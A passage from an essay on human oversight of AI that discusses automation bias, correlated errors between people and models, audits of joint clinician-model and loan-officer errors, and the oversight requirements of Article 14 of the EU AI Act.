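People who learn from several models might be less likely to adopt the quirks of any one. This depends on the models being different, and Goel's results suggest that capable models are becoming more alike. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which nine leading models, judging as a panel, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Showing an officer LIME and SHAP attributions side by side would help even less, because both describe the same model.

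People may also give too much weight to agreement between sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses "correlation neglect", in which a person treats overlapping sources as if they were independent. An officer who gets the same warning against seasonal firms from three assistants may feel three times as sure, even though all three learned it from the same data. If the warning is wrong, using several assistants could speed up her shift toward their shared mistake.

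Giving different people different advice may work better. Fügener and colleagues suggest this and report that such measures performed well for both individuals and groups. This may preserve variety within a team, but their study tested advice on pictures, not explanations. Nobody seems to have tested whether explanations from several models change people's concepts less than explanations from one.

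### Regular tests without the AI

Testing people without the AI can show when they are becoming less independent of it, though it doesn't make them more independent. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital record its clinicians' unaided diagnoses, run the model on the same cases, and count how often both are wrong. The hospital would repeat this audit after every major update, because a model can become more accurate on average while its remaining errors shift to cases that clinicians also get wrong. They have not tried this framework in a hospital.

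Audits of joint errors between clinicians and models need many cases, because these errors are rare. In one example, a hospital accepts a model only if it has enough data to be sure that joint errors don't exceed 1.2 times the rate expected from chance. Even a clinician and a model with unrelated errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of those with 20,000.

A bank could learn more from fewer cases by testing the officer on bad loans that the model is known to have missed. Suppose she reviews 200 of these loans without the model. If she normally misses 10% of bad loans and her errors are unrelated to the model's, she should miss about 20. If the correlation is 0.5, she should miss about 110. These loans might just be hard to judge, so the bank would need to compare her results with those on other loans of similar difficulty. It would also need a result from before she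 began using the model, to distinguish what she learned by using it from what the two already had in common.

This requires someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid that requirement by asking about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If two checkers accept both claims, they must share an error, and nobody has to know which claim is true. But the method finds only contradictions. If an officer and a model both count seasonal firms as unstable, they will do so consistently, so the method would miss the kind of shared error that concept shift is most likely to produce.

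### What Article 14 requires

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that laws on data and AI often rely on human oversight as a safeguard. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output.

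Some evidence suggests that awareness isn't enough. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six invented cases. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones. Amoei and colleagues put the difference at 14 to 18 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it didn't eliminate it.

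Automation bias, as Article 14 describes it, is also a form of reliance. An officer could be fully aware of this bias and reject the model's advice whenever she disagreed, yet still disagree too rarely because she has learned to sort firms as the model does. The article doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers and systems make the same mistakes. Its requirement that overseers understand the system could even encourage concept shift if they learn the system's concepts without learning where those concepts fail.

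Article 14 has a stronger rule for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, including in policing and border control, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But if both people learned what a match looks like from the same system, they could be more likely to miss the same things as each other and the system.
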